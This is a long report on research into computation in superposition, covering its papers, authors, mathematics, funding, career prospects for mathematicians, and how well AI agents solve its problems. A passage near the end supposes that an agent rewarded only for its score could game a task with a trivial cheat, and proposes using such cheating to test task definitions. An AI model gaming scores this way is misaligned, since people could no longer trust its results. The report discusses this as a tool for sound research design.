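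The subject grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition*, written by 16 people, mostly at Anthropic, and published on the company's website. The theory itself began in January 2024 with *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a long forum post by Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni. The newest work in the table is *The Ball and the Box*, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have also released under the title *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. A dash means no acknowledged support is known.

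| Work | Date | Authors | Affiliation at the time | Place of publication | Acknowledged support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Sept 2022 | 16 | Mostly Anthropic | Company website | – |
| *Toward a Mathematical Framework* | Jan 2024 | 3 | Apollo Research, Cadenza Labs, IHES | Forum | Apollo Research |
| Hänni and colleagues | Aug 2024 | 4 | Cadenza Labs, Caltech, Apollo Research | ICML workshop | – |
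| Adler and Shavit | Sept 2024 | 2 | MIT, Red Hat | Preprint, then ICLR 2026 | – |
| *Circuits in Superposition* | Oct 2024 | 2 | Apollo Research | Forum | Apollo Research |
| *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* | June 2025 | 4 | Apollo Research (mentor) | Forum, then preprint | – |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | June 2025 | 2 | Independent, Goodfire | Forum | – |
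| Newgas | July 2025 | 1 | Independent | Preprint | – |
| *Rotations in Superposition* | Dec 2025 | 2 | Independent, Goodfire | Forum | Coefficient Giving, Goodfire |
| *Ping pong computation in superposition* | Dec 2025 | 1 | Independent | Forum | – |
| *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* | July 2026 | 2 | FAR.AI | Forum and preprint | – |
| Li and colleagues | Oct 2026 | 6 | UNSW, Sydney, Cambridge | Preprint | – |

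Thirty-seven people wrote these twelve works, and only six wrote more than one. Mendel and Lucius Bushnaq each wrote three, while Hänni, Vaintrob, Linda Linsefors and Stefan Heimersheim each wrote two. Seven of the twelve works have at least one of these six as a co-author. *Toy Models of Superposition* has 16 authors, none of whom wrote any of the other eleven works.

The number of repeat authors rises to twelve if we add three closely related works from earlier sections: the study of sign patterns by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, the study of error correction in language models, and the survey by Shi and colleagues. The twelve still fall into three groups that have never written a paper together.

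The largest group formed around Apollo Research. When the January 2024 post appeared, Mendel was a research scientist there and Hänni was a contractor. Hänni also worked for Cadenza Labs, another AI safety group. Vaintrob was a postdoc at IHES, a French institute for mathematics and theoretical physics. Lawrence Chan joined the three for the workshop paper. Bushnaq and Mendel then wrote *Circuits in Superposition* at Apollo Research, and Bushnaq wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2* with Linsefors, an independent researcher.

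These people already knew one another's work. In January 2024, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni thanked 24 people for discussions, including Bushnaq and Heimersheim, who had not yet published on the theory. Heimersheim later co-wrote both studies of whether the 50-neuron network computes in superposition, the second at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, at MIT and the software company Red Hat, form the core of another group. They took their main problem from the January 2024 forum post, which they call groundbreaking, though its authors considered it rough. They had a preprint out eight months later, and the paper appeared at one of the main machine-learning conferences.

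The last group is the newest. *The Ball and the Box* has six authors, of whom three work at the University of Sydney, two at the University of New South Wales, also in Sydney, and one at Cambridge. Three of the six had written the survey with José Miguel Hernández-Lobato a month earlier. Other university researchers took up the related question of storage in 2026. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, for example, published their count of storable features at the Conference on Learning Theory.

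Three independent researchers, Linsefors, Adam Newgas and Alex Gibson, wrote or co-wrote four of the twelve works, all in 2025.

### From private notes to public corrections

The January 2024 post was a lightly edited version of notes its authors had kept for about four months. One reader put it at 22,000 words. The authors released it unfinished because they saw others thinking along similar lines and didn't want anyone to duplicate the work. They also wanted to give other researchers concrete problems and to hear about mistakes before spending more time on what might be nonsense. They invited anyone interested to write a cleaner version.

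They were also unusually exact about who did what. Mendel and Hänni posed the universal AND task, Vaintrob found the first construction, and Hänni worked out a version for overlapping inputs. Mendel led the writing. Nix Goldowsky-Dill of Apollo Research wrote an early summary but declined to be an author.

Some of the research then took place in the comments. A reader asked for more on whether networks compute ANDs without any special design. The authors replied with a preliminary experiment in which they froze a random first layer and trained only the read-offs. They also included a sketch by Hänni of why this should work. Seven months later, the sketch had become Theorem 3 of the workshop paper. In the same exchange, the authors suggested training with a loss exponent above two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a systematic test of such exponents two and a half years later.

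In the comments, a self-described critic of superposition was largely won over by the post but raised a serious objection, which was that it relied heavily on errors having random signs. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the features one layer computes tend to have directions with positive overlaps. If the next layer reads them directly, the errors add up instead of canceling. After talking to Mendel, the commenter thought that biases might help, but that two ANDs with a shared input would still overlap in this way. The correction layers in the workshop paper connect features with random signs, which makes such errors cancel on average.

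*Circuits in Superposition* shows how a mistake can go uncorrected for months in this process. The post appeared in October 2024. A commenter reported an error in its noise calculation and added that Bushnaq had already suggested a different construction that seemed to work. The full correction came out in June 2025, subtitled "Now with Less Wrong Math". A warning appeared at the top of the original post in August, ten months after publication. Until then, readers who skipped the comments could have assumed the calculation was correct.

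Linsefors checked the new calculation by coding a small hand-built network, which exposed problems that were not visible in the algebra. For example, Linsefors and Bushnaq noticed only then that the construction has to reassign circuits to neurons at every layer. The rotation circuits then violated the assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, and the pair published another revision in December 2025.

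That revision led to new work within two weeks. Gibson asked in the comments whether the network could protect the signals that switch circuits on, and what capacity would remain if it had to prevent false activations by design. One of the developers answered at length and suggested a call in January. By 29 December, Gibson had published the error-free construction for one active circuit.

Gibson described himself as "kinda obsessed" with such toy networks but unsure how to score them. In the discussion of *Ping pong computation in superposition*, he argued that it is useful to pick a mathematically well-defined task and optimise constructions for it, but that good tasks are hard to find. The memorisation challenge of July 2026 sets a well-defined task, since it scores every entry by how many facts a network of a given size stores.

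This way of working is fast and open, but it provides little independent checking. Only two of the twelve works are known to have gone through a conference or workshop. Those who found the errors in the circuit constructions were mostly building on them, so mistakes in a result that nobody builds on could go unnoticed much longer. The workshop paper, for instance, still has only a three-sentence sketch for its theorem on deep circuits.

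### What mathematics does the work use?

Most of the early proofs need only basic probability, mainly Chernoff bounds on randomly drawn connections. A mathematician who has taken a course on the probabilistic method could follow the universal AND construction without knowing any machine learning.

The lower bounds draw on coding theory. Adler and Shavit explain their counting argument by imagining that one person sends another a message encoded as a network's weights. If the weights usually took fewer bits than the message, the two people could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

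Adler and Shavit use error-correcting codes to allow for networks that make mistakes. For ANDs in a prescribed order, they use a type of permutation-based code that dates from 1965.

Adler and Shavit use a different code when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. If the network must compute a chosen million of two million candidate ANDs, a standard result called the Gilbert–Varshamov bound guarantees a large collection of choices in which any two differ in at least half a million places. Following their proof for errors on up to one eighth of the test inputs gives a minimum of about 180,000 bits. The minimum was about 14.5 million bits with a prescribed order and errors on 10% of inputs. Much of the published lower bound therefore comes from the order of the outputs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their bounds for the unordered task are looser.

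Combinatorics matters most in the circuit constructions, which need many sets of neurons, with any two sets sharing at most one neuron. *Circuits in Superposition 2* uses prime-number spacings to find such sets and asks readers for a better method. A classical construction improves on it. The construction arranges 246 neurons in six columns of 41. Each pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 40 defines a set containing the neuron at height a·i + b in column i, wrapping around from the top of the column to the bottom. Any two of these sets share at most one neuron because 41 is prime. This gives 41² = 1,681 sets of six neurons, compared with the 557 sets in the rotation experiment. Coding theorists know the same pattern as a simple Reed–Solomon code.

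More circuits would not have helped in that experiment, because even 557 produced too much noise. But the same idea could spread the existing circuits more widely. Eight columns of 29 neurons give 841 sets of eight, enough for all 557 circuits. Using these sets would reduce the largest error that one active circuit can cause through a shared neuron by a quarter.

Circuit complexity, the study of how many logic gates a computation needs, provides the task and some evidence of its limits. Adler and Shavit credit their link to the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture to a personal communication from Ryan Williams in February 2025, five months after their first preprint. They add that a better construction would have consequences for the theory of threshold circuits, so work on superposition could also contribute to circuit complexity.

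The most advanced mathematics so far is in *The Ball and the Box*. Li and colleagues use an exact formula for the readings that comes from work on sparse superposition codes, a method for sending messages over noisy channels. They find the best weights and bias with convex optimisation. They use extreme-value theory, which describes the largest or smallest of many random numbers, to predict how often all the outputs are right.

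Their predicted success rate of 15.4% at the centre of the transition, for example, is the chance that no AND wrongly outputs 1 (about 29.8%) multiplied by the chance that no AND wrongly outputs 0 (about 51.6%). The two events are nearly independent because the first depends on the highest readings and the second on the lowest readings of active features.

Li and colleagues also point out that the gap between their two demands has precedents. Robert McEliece and colleagues found in 1987 that the capacity of an associative memory, an early type of neural network, depends on which errors one counts. Physicists who study disordered materials similarly distinguish an average dominated by rare cases from the behaviour of a typical case.

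None of these tools describes how a network learns, so a proof that training finds the constructions would need other mathematics.

### Have mentored programmes produced any of it?

Mentored programmes, in which newcomers work on a project with an experienced researcher, have produced little of the theory. The clearest exception is *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas-Medina and Giorgi Giglemiani worked on it under Heimersheim's supervision in two such programmes, MARS and SPAR. Their project was mainly experimental. They found out why an existing network of 50 neurons performed so well.

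The January 2024 post and *Circuits in Superposition* credit Apollo Research in their acknowledgements, and *Rotations in Superposition* credits its funders. None of the three acknowledges MATS or LASR Labs, two better-known programmes. Adler and Shavit, and Li and colleagues, held established positions when they wrote their papers.

Part of the reason may be that a mentored project usually lasts a few months. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni needed about four months to produce rough notes and another seven to turn one section into a workshop paper. The error in *Circuits in Superposition* took more than eight months to correct in full. A newcomer can finish experiments on a small network in a few months, but a new construction with a reliable error analysis is a riskier choice.

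### Where does the money come from?

Ordinary salaries have probably paid for most of the theory. Anthropic employed most of the people who wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, and universities or Red Hat employed those who wrote the academic papers. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni thank Apollo Research for supporting their notes, and Bushnaq and Mendel did their work on circuits there. Apollo Research had a part in four of the twelve works: the January 2024 post, the workshop paper, *Circuits in Superposition* and the mentored project that Heimersheim supervised.

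The work is also cheap. Three people spent four months on the original notes, which is at most one person-year and probably much less, since they had other duties. The rotation network ran on a laptop. Li and colleagues simulate a trillion features by drawing only the few readings that matter. Almost all of the cost is people's time, so even a small grant could help an independent researcher.

*Rotations in Superposition* is the one work with a known outside funder. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge support from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and from Goodfire. Bushnaq had moved to Goodfire by then, so Goodfire's support may have been only his working time. The acknowledgement includes no amount, period or grant programme.

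In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a call for technical AI safety research, with plans to spend about $40 million. Its guide to the call, *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 research areas. A star marks the funder's favourite topics, and a dagger marks those for which it sets a high bar. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the funder says it also expects to support some work outside these areas.

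The forum version of the guide links to *Circuits in Superposition*, so the funder knew about the theory. But the guide links to hundreds of papers and posts, so a single link is weak evidence that the funder planned to pay for more work on the theory. *Rotations in Superposition* received support later that year, which may have come from this call, though the acknowledgement doesn't confirm this.

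The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, could also pay for such work. It has more than £15 million from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropists, and interpretability is one of its research areas. Its description of that area emphasises detecting deception and hidden capabilities inside a model, and intervening to change what the model does. An applicant working on a capacity bound or a hand-built network would have to explain how the work serves those goals, which is difficult while no safety tool in use relies on the theory.

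## Does the work offer stable positions?

People mostly develop this theory on short-term funding or alongside a job they hold for another reason. Ten researchers contributed to nine of the twelve main works, and none of the ten appears to hold a post devoted mainly to computation in superposition. A mathematician could find funding for several months of this work, but a lasting job would almost certainly involve other duties.

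### Where ten of the authors are now

The table gives each person's latest known position, with a year where the information is older.

| Researcher | Latest known position | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|
| Nir Shavit | MIT and Red Hat | Professorship and company job |
| Micah Adler | MIT (2024) | University post, type unclear |
| Stefan Heimersheim | Google DeepMind | Company job |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Goodfire | Company job |
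| Jake Mendel | Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking |
| Lawrence Chan | Cal OES, California's emergency services office | State government |
| Linda Linsefors | Independent researcher, adviser to AI Safety Camp | Grant support in 2025 |
| Adam Newgas | MATS (2025) | Temporary programme |
| Kaarel Hänni | Cadenza Labs, contractor for Apollo Research (2024) | Current post unclear |
| Dmitry Vaintrob | Postdoc at IHES (2024) | Current post unclear |

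Mendel, Bushnaq and Heimersheim have all left Apollo Research. Mendel joined Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, in November 2024, a month after *Circuits in Superposition* appeared. An early staff profile (Open Philanthropy, *Jake Mendel*) lists him as a program associate. He is now a senior program officer for "short timelines special projects" (Coefficient Giving, *Jake Mendel*). After a year in the job, he wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the work was more impactful and more enjoyable than he had expected. He was also advertising vacancies on his team at the time.

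Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI until February 2026 and then joined Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*. His two studies with Ferreira da Silva, on the 50-neuron network and on error correction in language models, came out five months after he left. Within weeks of those studies, he published posts on quite different interpretability questions.

Bushnaq probably comes closest to being paid to work on the theory. Goodfire supported *Rotations in Superposition*, and the memorisation challenge followed in July 2026. But only four of the 15 forum posts Bushnaq wrote or co-wrote between October 2024 and August 2026 are about computation in superposition. Several others are about parameter decomposition.

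Chan, who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, still does alignment research but now works at Cal OES. Chan previously worked at METR, which evaluates AI models, and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The two independent researchers have had less settled careers. Linsefors, a physicist by training, helped to run AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field. The camp's team wrote in a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects directly, that she would take a break from organising but stay on as an adviser. Newgas started his projects to learn, and had trouble finding collaborators because scheduling conflicts kept him out of other people's projects. He then joined MATS, a mentored research programme. His website still covers both AI safety and game development, the field where most of his contacts worked when he began.

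Shavit has the most secure position of the ten. He is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT and a member of Red Hat's technical staff, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly's *Nir Shavit*. He co-founded Neural Magic, a start-up that Red Hat bought in 2025. Dan Alistarh, his co-author on the study of sign patterns, was a founding employee of Neural Magic and is a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Both had established careers before they wrote about superposition, so their posts offer little evidence about the prospects of someone who starts with this subject.

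### How the routes compare

Short programmes are the easiest to compare because several publish their terms. Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit formerly called PIBBSS, runs three of the programmes below, one of them with Iliad, a group that organises mathematical work on AI safety. Evans, who leads an AI safety team in Berkeley, recommends the Astra Fellowship to people who want to join the team.

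| Programme | Terms | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Research residency, with Iliad | 6 weeks in London, $6,000–15,000 in total | PhD students and postdocs in mathematics, physics and computing |
| Summer research fellowship | 3 months with a mentor, about 20 places | Researchers from the sciences of complex systems |
| MATS | 12 weeks in Berkeley, then an optional 6–12 months | New researchers, working with a mentor |
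| Astra Fellowship | 6 months in Berkeley, with visas for foreigners | People seeking to join a research team |
| Affiliate programme | 6–12 months, $6,000–10,000 a month | Established researchers |

Constructions in this theory have taken many months to get right, so longer programmes suit the work better. The affiliateship fits best, but it is for people who already have a research record.

An **independent grant** lets applicants choose their own problem if they can persuade a funder that it matters. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the main obstacle is that very few people can vet proposals, even though philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years. Coefficient Giving expects a new grantmaker to distribute more than $30 million in the first year, enough to support about 300 researchers for a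 year at $8,000 a month each. Such a grantmaker has little time to study a small proposal about capacity bounds, though at least one person at the funder, Mendel, would understand it.

A **company interpretability team** offers a salaried job, but the company sets the priorities. In February 2026 Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with two of its staff. It is much richer than most non-profits in the field. It mainly plans to turn interpretability into tools for businesses, so how much theory its staff can do depends partly on how well those tools sell. Goodfire has also announced a fellowship for interpretability research. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now favour problems with quicker practical results, so a job spent mainly on this theory is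 less likely there.

Work at a **non-profit** can be closer to the subject. Brill, a former astrophysicist, works at Principles of Intelligence on mathematical and empirical models of how AI systems form internal representations of the world. But a non-profit post is only as secure as the organisation's grants. Principles of Intelligence listed Open Philanthropy as one of four funders, and Open Philanthropy, under its new name, also supported *Rotations in Superposition*. Someone who moves from a grant to a non-profit may therefore still depend on the same funder.

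A university post offers the most freedom in the long run but takes the longest to reach. Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian both left fellowships at Harvard's Kempner Institute for faculty jobs (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). Saphra arrived in 2023 and became an assistant professor at Boston University in July 2026, while Damian went to MIT. A three-year fellowship gives a mathematician time to finish several papers, including some on safer subjects. A hiring committee will want a record that specialists in computer science or machine learning recognise, and Adler and Shavit's conference paper shows that work on superposition can contribute to one. An assistant professor normally still has to earn tenure.

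Mathematicians who already have a university post may need only a short visit to get started. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week programme on AI safety in November and December 2025. The organisers noted in their announcement, *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, that many mathematicians want to contribute.

### A year on a grant

The affiliate programme's rates give a rough idea of what a year of independent work would pay. The calculation below assumes that tax and insurance take 30% of the stipend, though this share varies a lot between countries. It also assumes the researcher waits three months for the next award, so one year's money has to last 15 months.

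| | $6,000 a month | $8,000 a month | $10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend for 12 months | $72,000 | $96,000 | $120,000 |
| After tax and insurance | $50,400 | $67,200 | $84,000 |
| Per month over 12 months | $4,200 | $5,600 | $7,000 |
| Per month over 15 months | $3,360 | $4,480 | $5,600 |

Research costs are small enough to ignore here, but gaps between awards matter a lot. If a six-month award is followed by the same three-month wait, income averaged over the nine months is $2,800 a month at the lowest rate and about $4,670 at the highest. A researcher on six-month awards would also have to write applications twice as often, usually before the current project had produced much to put in them.

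A researcher who follows a six-week residency with a six-month affiliateship earns between $42,000 and $75,000 before tax, and still has no income for four and a half months of the year.

### Do the training programmes lead to jobs?

Fellowships lead some people to jobs in AI safety, but the published figures don't include a success rate for theorists. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, says its fellowships have supported 446 researchers. That number includes everyone who took part, whatever they did afterwards.

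Wes Gurnee, who worked on extracting concepts from superposition in an early MATS cohort, is the closest individual case to this theory. He then finished a PhD at MIT and joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. The winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 fellows, and programmes tend to feature their successes, so his path may not be typical. He had also finished his doctorate by the time Anthropic hired him, so we can't tell how much MATS contributed.

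AI Safety Camp has published a list of jobs that its former participants hold. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* counts two founders and four employees at Apollo Research and two employees at Timaeus, both AI safety research groups. The list extends beyond research to the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI. The organisers count only the positions they know about and say that many more alumni are doing PhDs or independent research. Some of the people on the list would probably have found similar jobs without the camp.

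MATS also deliberately reduced the share of interpretability projects in its winter 2025 cohort in favour of evaluations, oversight and control (ways to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy). It had no shortage of mentors, since 87 applied and together asked for 223 fellows. Even a fellow mentored by Mendel, one of the theory's founders, might not learn any of it. Fellows in Mendel's stream, described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, investigate grants, interview experts and help to write calls for proposals.

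A Manifund commenter called Kaarel, probably Hänni, thinks most such programmes mainly produce programmers for AI companies and people who write poor conference papers, with PIBBSS as the main exception. The comment endorsed a proposed one-year fellowship for original thinking about alignment, so it was partly an argument for funding a competitor to these programmes. Still, it is consistent with the small part that mentored programmes have played in this theory.

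### Proofs or experiments?

Experimental work has helped more than theory in getting a job at a large AI company, at least in the two cases closest to the theory. Before Heimersheim joined Google DeepMind, he published mostly experimental work, on subjects such as detecting deception and removing parts of a language model without harming it. Gurnee develops methods for extracting circuits from Anthropic's models. Neither career suggests that a company would hire someone for work on capacity bounds alone. A theorist who can also train small networks and test predictions on them could work for many more employers.

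Within the theory, careful proof is the scarcer skill. In *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*, one of the workshop paper's four authors recalls reading Adler and Shavit and thinking, "this is what real computer scientists are like". The author writes that much of the earlier team's work had felt, by comparison, like pointing to proof sketches that would probably work out. The author had expected to make the counting argument rigorous easily for networks that make mistakes, but found it was not easy.

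The same post credits Vaintrob, "a real mathematician", with later proving all of the team's results. But the workshop paper contains no complete proof of its theorem on deep circuits. Writing one out and checking it would be a useful first project for a newcomer and would require no experience training networks.

### Is it a reasonable bet for a mathematician?

The best reason to enter the field is that it is small and a newcomer can quickly reach new results, as Gibson did with his error-free construction. Several open problems are narrow enough to state in a sentence, such as whether giving each AND its own weights can reduce the width needed to get every output right.

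Mathematicians who work on this theory also learn about random constructions, error-correcting codes and the statistics of extreme values, which all have uses across computer science. A year of this work therefore needn't be wasted if the theory turns out to matter little for language models. Detailed knowledge of one company's interpretability software would be harder to use elsewhere.

The small number of researchers is also a weakness, because a newcomer has few potential collaborators, referees or employers who can judge the work, and the departure of one or two people can halt a line of research. Even the subject's developers disagree about its importance, so a specialist could solve a difficult problem and still not be helped by the result in the next job application. Well-posed problems are also the kind that AI systems now solve fastest, so building a career only on them is riskier.

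These risks are small for researchers with a secure university post, who can add the subject to their existing work with little effort. For other researchers, it makes more sense as one project among several than as a profession. A funded year is long enough to produce a construction and test it on a hand-built network, which would give them a proof and an experiment to show employers with no particular interest in superposition.

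## How much of this work can AI systems do?

AI systems can already find constructions and prove bounds of the kind this theory needs if someone first states the task exactly. There is much less evidence that they can choose a good task or judge whether it resembles anything in a real network.

### Agents on the memorisation challenge

The best evidence from the field itself concerns the memorisation challenge of July 2026, in which the goal is to write weights by hand that store as many random facts as a trained network. When every fact had to be right, trained networks stored about 27 times as many facts as the researchers' own entry at one model size, and the gap was still growing.

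Within days, Lucius Bushnaq, who had helped write the challenge, reported that he and Dan Braun had set AI agents to work on it, using the published post as the prompt. The agents found hand-coded solutions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. Bushnaq wanted to verify the solutions further before posting them, and his comment included no figures or description of the algorithms.

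If the solutions hold up, the agents did in days what human designers had not yet managed. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) described a construction that month that came within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained networks, though in a somewhat different setting.

The challenge suits agents because a program can score any proposed algorithm by counting the facts it stores, so an agent can try many ideas without waiting for a person to judge them. But the researchers ultimately want an explanation of how networks store facts, which the score doesn't measure. The rules forbid gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers but allow direct calculations such as ridge regression. The difference is small, since ridge regression calculates in one step the weights that training on a penalised squared error would approach gradually. One reader had a direct solution for a related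 kind of layer but described it as basically gradient descent. An agent could also obey the rules and match the trained networks without explaining much.

To address this problem, Bushnaq next had the agents look for solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks. He had feared that this goal was too vague for them, but they seemed to be making progress.

Resemblance to a trained network can also be misleading. For example, trained weights form three rough clusters, and an agent could reproduce those clusters while assigning the weights to completely different neurons. A stricter test would be to predict something new about a trained network, such as which facts it loses when a particular neuron is removed. Agents could be scored on that too, but someone would first have to decide that it was the right test.

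The researchers had already delegated a smaller task for their own entry to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote the script that spreads the neurons evenly over the labels. They checked that the script's output looked good but didn't study the method further, because they saw no reason it would matter.

### Writing and repairing weights

Language models can also write network weights directly. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can identify what a small network does from its raw weights, repair it, or write a working one from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the researchers for releasing complete logs but finds their eight experiments uneven. Some cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems the team designed.

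In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra wrote networks that played games better than the original team's trained baselines, but it did much worse at writing networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first layer of these networks detected strokes, loops and other patches of ink, and the second matched them against several hand-drawn variants of each digit. Over three runs, the networks classified 49.6% of the test images correctly. A network of the same size reached 96.7% after training, and simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%.

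When the task was to recognise rotated digits, Astra's networks scored 49.4% on those and only 18–22% on upright ones, so Astra had designed them for the rotated images, and its failure didn't come from recalling a stored solution badly. The replication concludes that writing weights works best when there is an explicit procedure to translate into weights, which knowing roughly what a 7 looks like doesn't provide.

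Most constructions in the theory of computation in superposition are explicit. The wiring for universal AND follows from a short rule, and so do the weights of the rotation circuits. Current models should therefore be good at building and testing these constructions. Explaining a trained language model is harder because nobody has the program that its weights implement.

Repairing a network falls between these two cases. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), an agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters. Another agent then received the damaged network without being told that anything was wrong. It had 25 minutes and could run the network only 50 times. The best of 19 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most recovered between 10% and 38%. Gemini 4 Neon's recovery rose from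 25% to 83% when it had two hours.

The agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid correct edits that had not yet improved the score. This could cause problems in work on superposition, where a construction may fail until several parts are right. The rotation circuits, for example, needed several changes to the original construction. An agent that keeps only changes that help immediately could discard the first part of such a repair.

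### Proving a stated bound

AI systems have already contributed to at least one of the theory's proofs. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, by Li and colleagues, is about the width a layer needs for every output to be right. The team members state that they developed the original ideas and the first draft themselves, and used AI tools to check the mathematics, fill in routine proof steps, help with code and polish the language. Routine steps can take up much of such a paper. The main text ends on page 14, while the appendices, which contain most of the detailed proofs, run from page 18 to past page 47. The team doesn't specify how much of this came from AI.

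Models can do considerably more than routine steps. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

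That is about one family of results for every eleven problems. If the open problems about superposition were as hard as those 4,000, trying the model on a dozen of them would produce about one result. The success rate could well be higher, because so few people have worked on the superposition problems that some may be fairly easy.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* leaves open one candidate problem. Li and colleagues prove their width for getting every output right only for directions with normally distributed coordinates. They don't know whether the same width applies when a coin flip sets each coordinate to +1/√D or −1/√D. They do prove that this change doesn't affect the leading term of the expected number of errors with the midpoint bias.

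The argument for coin flips is easy for inactive features. Once we fix the stored vector, their readings are independent of one another, because their directions played no part in producing it. Active features are harder to analyse, because each of their directions is a component of the vector it is used to read. The question is precise and has a likely answer, which simulations could check before anyone attempted a proof, so a newcomer could give it to a model today.

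OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also announced proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such checking would be particularly useful in this theory, where several published arguments are incomplete. For instance, Hänni and colleagues give only a three-sentence proof sketch for their theorem on deep circuits. Anyone formalising it would have to supply the missing steps or discover that they don't work. Lean would also have rejected the faulty step in Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition*, which assumed that small errors in one layer lead to small errors in the next.

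Lean would not have caught the next problem, the corrected argument's assumption that different circuits have uncorrelated weights, because it verifies only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Somebody still has to find out whether the premises fit the networks of interest. Linda Linsefors and Bushnaq found this assumption unsuitable only when they built the rotation circuits.

### Choosing what to prove

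OpenAI's results are evidence that a model can solve problems, but they provide little evidence about whether it can choose them. In this theory, choosing the problem has often been the main contribution. Much of what Li and colleagues prove follows from distinguishing two similar-sounding requirements, a vanishing expected number of errors and a high probability of no errors. Once both are written down, established tools from probability help a great deal in finding the widths.

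A badly chosen definition can make a task trivial. If Adler and Shavit had not chosen their test inputs carefully, a network that always outputs zeros would look almost perfect, and in Alex Gibson's circuit-packing task the input could carry the circuits' weights. An agent rewarded only for its score might well return one of these solutions.

Researchers could use this weakness to test a proposed task before anyone spends months on it, by asking agents to cheat at it. If an agent achieves a perfect score without computing anything interesting, the task's definition needs another condition. A person would still have to recognise the solution as a cheat and choose a condition that excludes it without also excluding what real networks do.

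### Comparing toy tasks with real networks

Neither a proof nor a high score on a toy task can show whether the task resembles a language model. The evidence that first convinced many researchers of superposition is in dispute. Early studies of the image model InceptionV1 found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, which seemed to show that the network had packed unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now blames the model's architecture and the weak tools of the time. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

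AI agents can help to test such claims, and Cammarata recommends using them to run experiments on a large scale. But the agents have to measure the right thing. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output for both a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and an unrelated prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron seems to serve unrelated purposes when judged by its inputs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

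Generating more descriptions of the same kind automatically would have repeated the mistake thousands of times. Shone and Dunlap avoided it by asking what each neuron contributes to the output. An AI system might have suggested this too, but none of the results above shows one making such a choice unprompted. Those results cover searches for constructions, repairs and proofs, where a program or a proof checker can check whether an attempt has succeeded.

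### What employers may reward

Automated proof makes a single proved bound weaker evidence of its author's ability. Writing out the missing proof for deep circuits would still help the field, but an employer would learn less from it about an applicant who could have gotten it from a model in an afternoon. Similarly, a funder asked to support six months of work on one stated bound can reasonably ask what happened when the applicant gave the problem to a model.

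Applicants may therefore have to show more of the work behind their results, such as why they chose the problem, which assumptions they tested, and what they learned from failed attempts. Explaining results also becomes more valuable as they become easier to produce. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and the mathematicians advising it described the October release as "The beginning, not the completion", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

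Especially few people can check and explain results in this theory. If a model can produce a new bound every few hours, the dozen or so researchers who developed most of the theory can't read everything it writes. With formal proofs, they wouldn't have to check the algebra, but they would still have to decide which theorems deserve attention.

Mathematicians also stand to gain, because employers in interpretability have tended to favour people who run experiments, and coding agents make it much easier for a theorist to build a small network and test a prediction on it. Engineers can use the same tools to obtain proofs, so neither skill sets an applicant apart as clearly as before. The memorisation challenge suggests that the ability to pose problems might, since agents beat Linsefors and Bushnaq's own construction within days but were working on a problem the two of them had posed.
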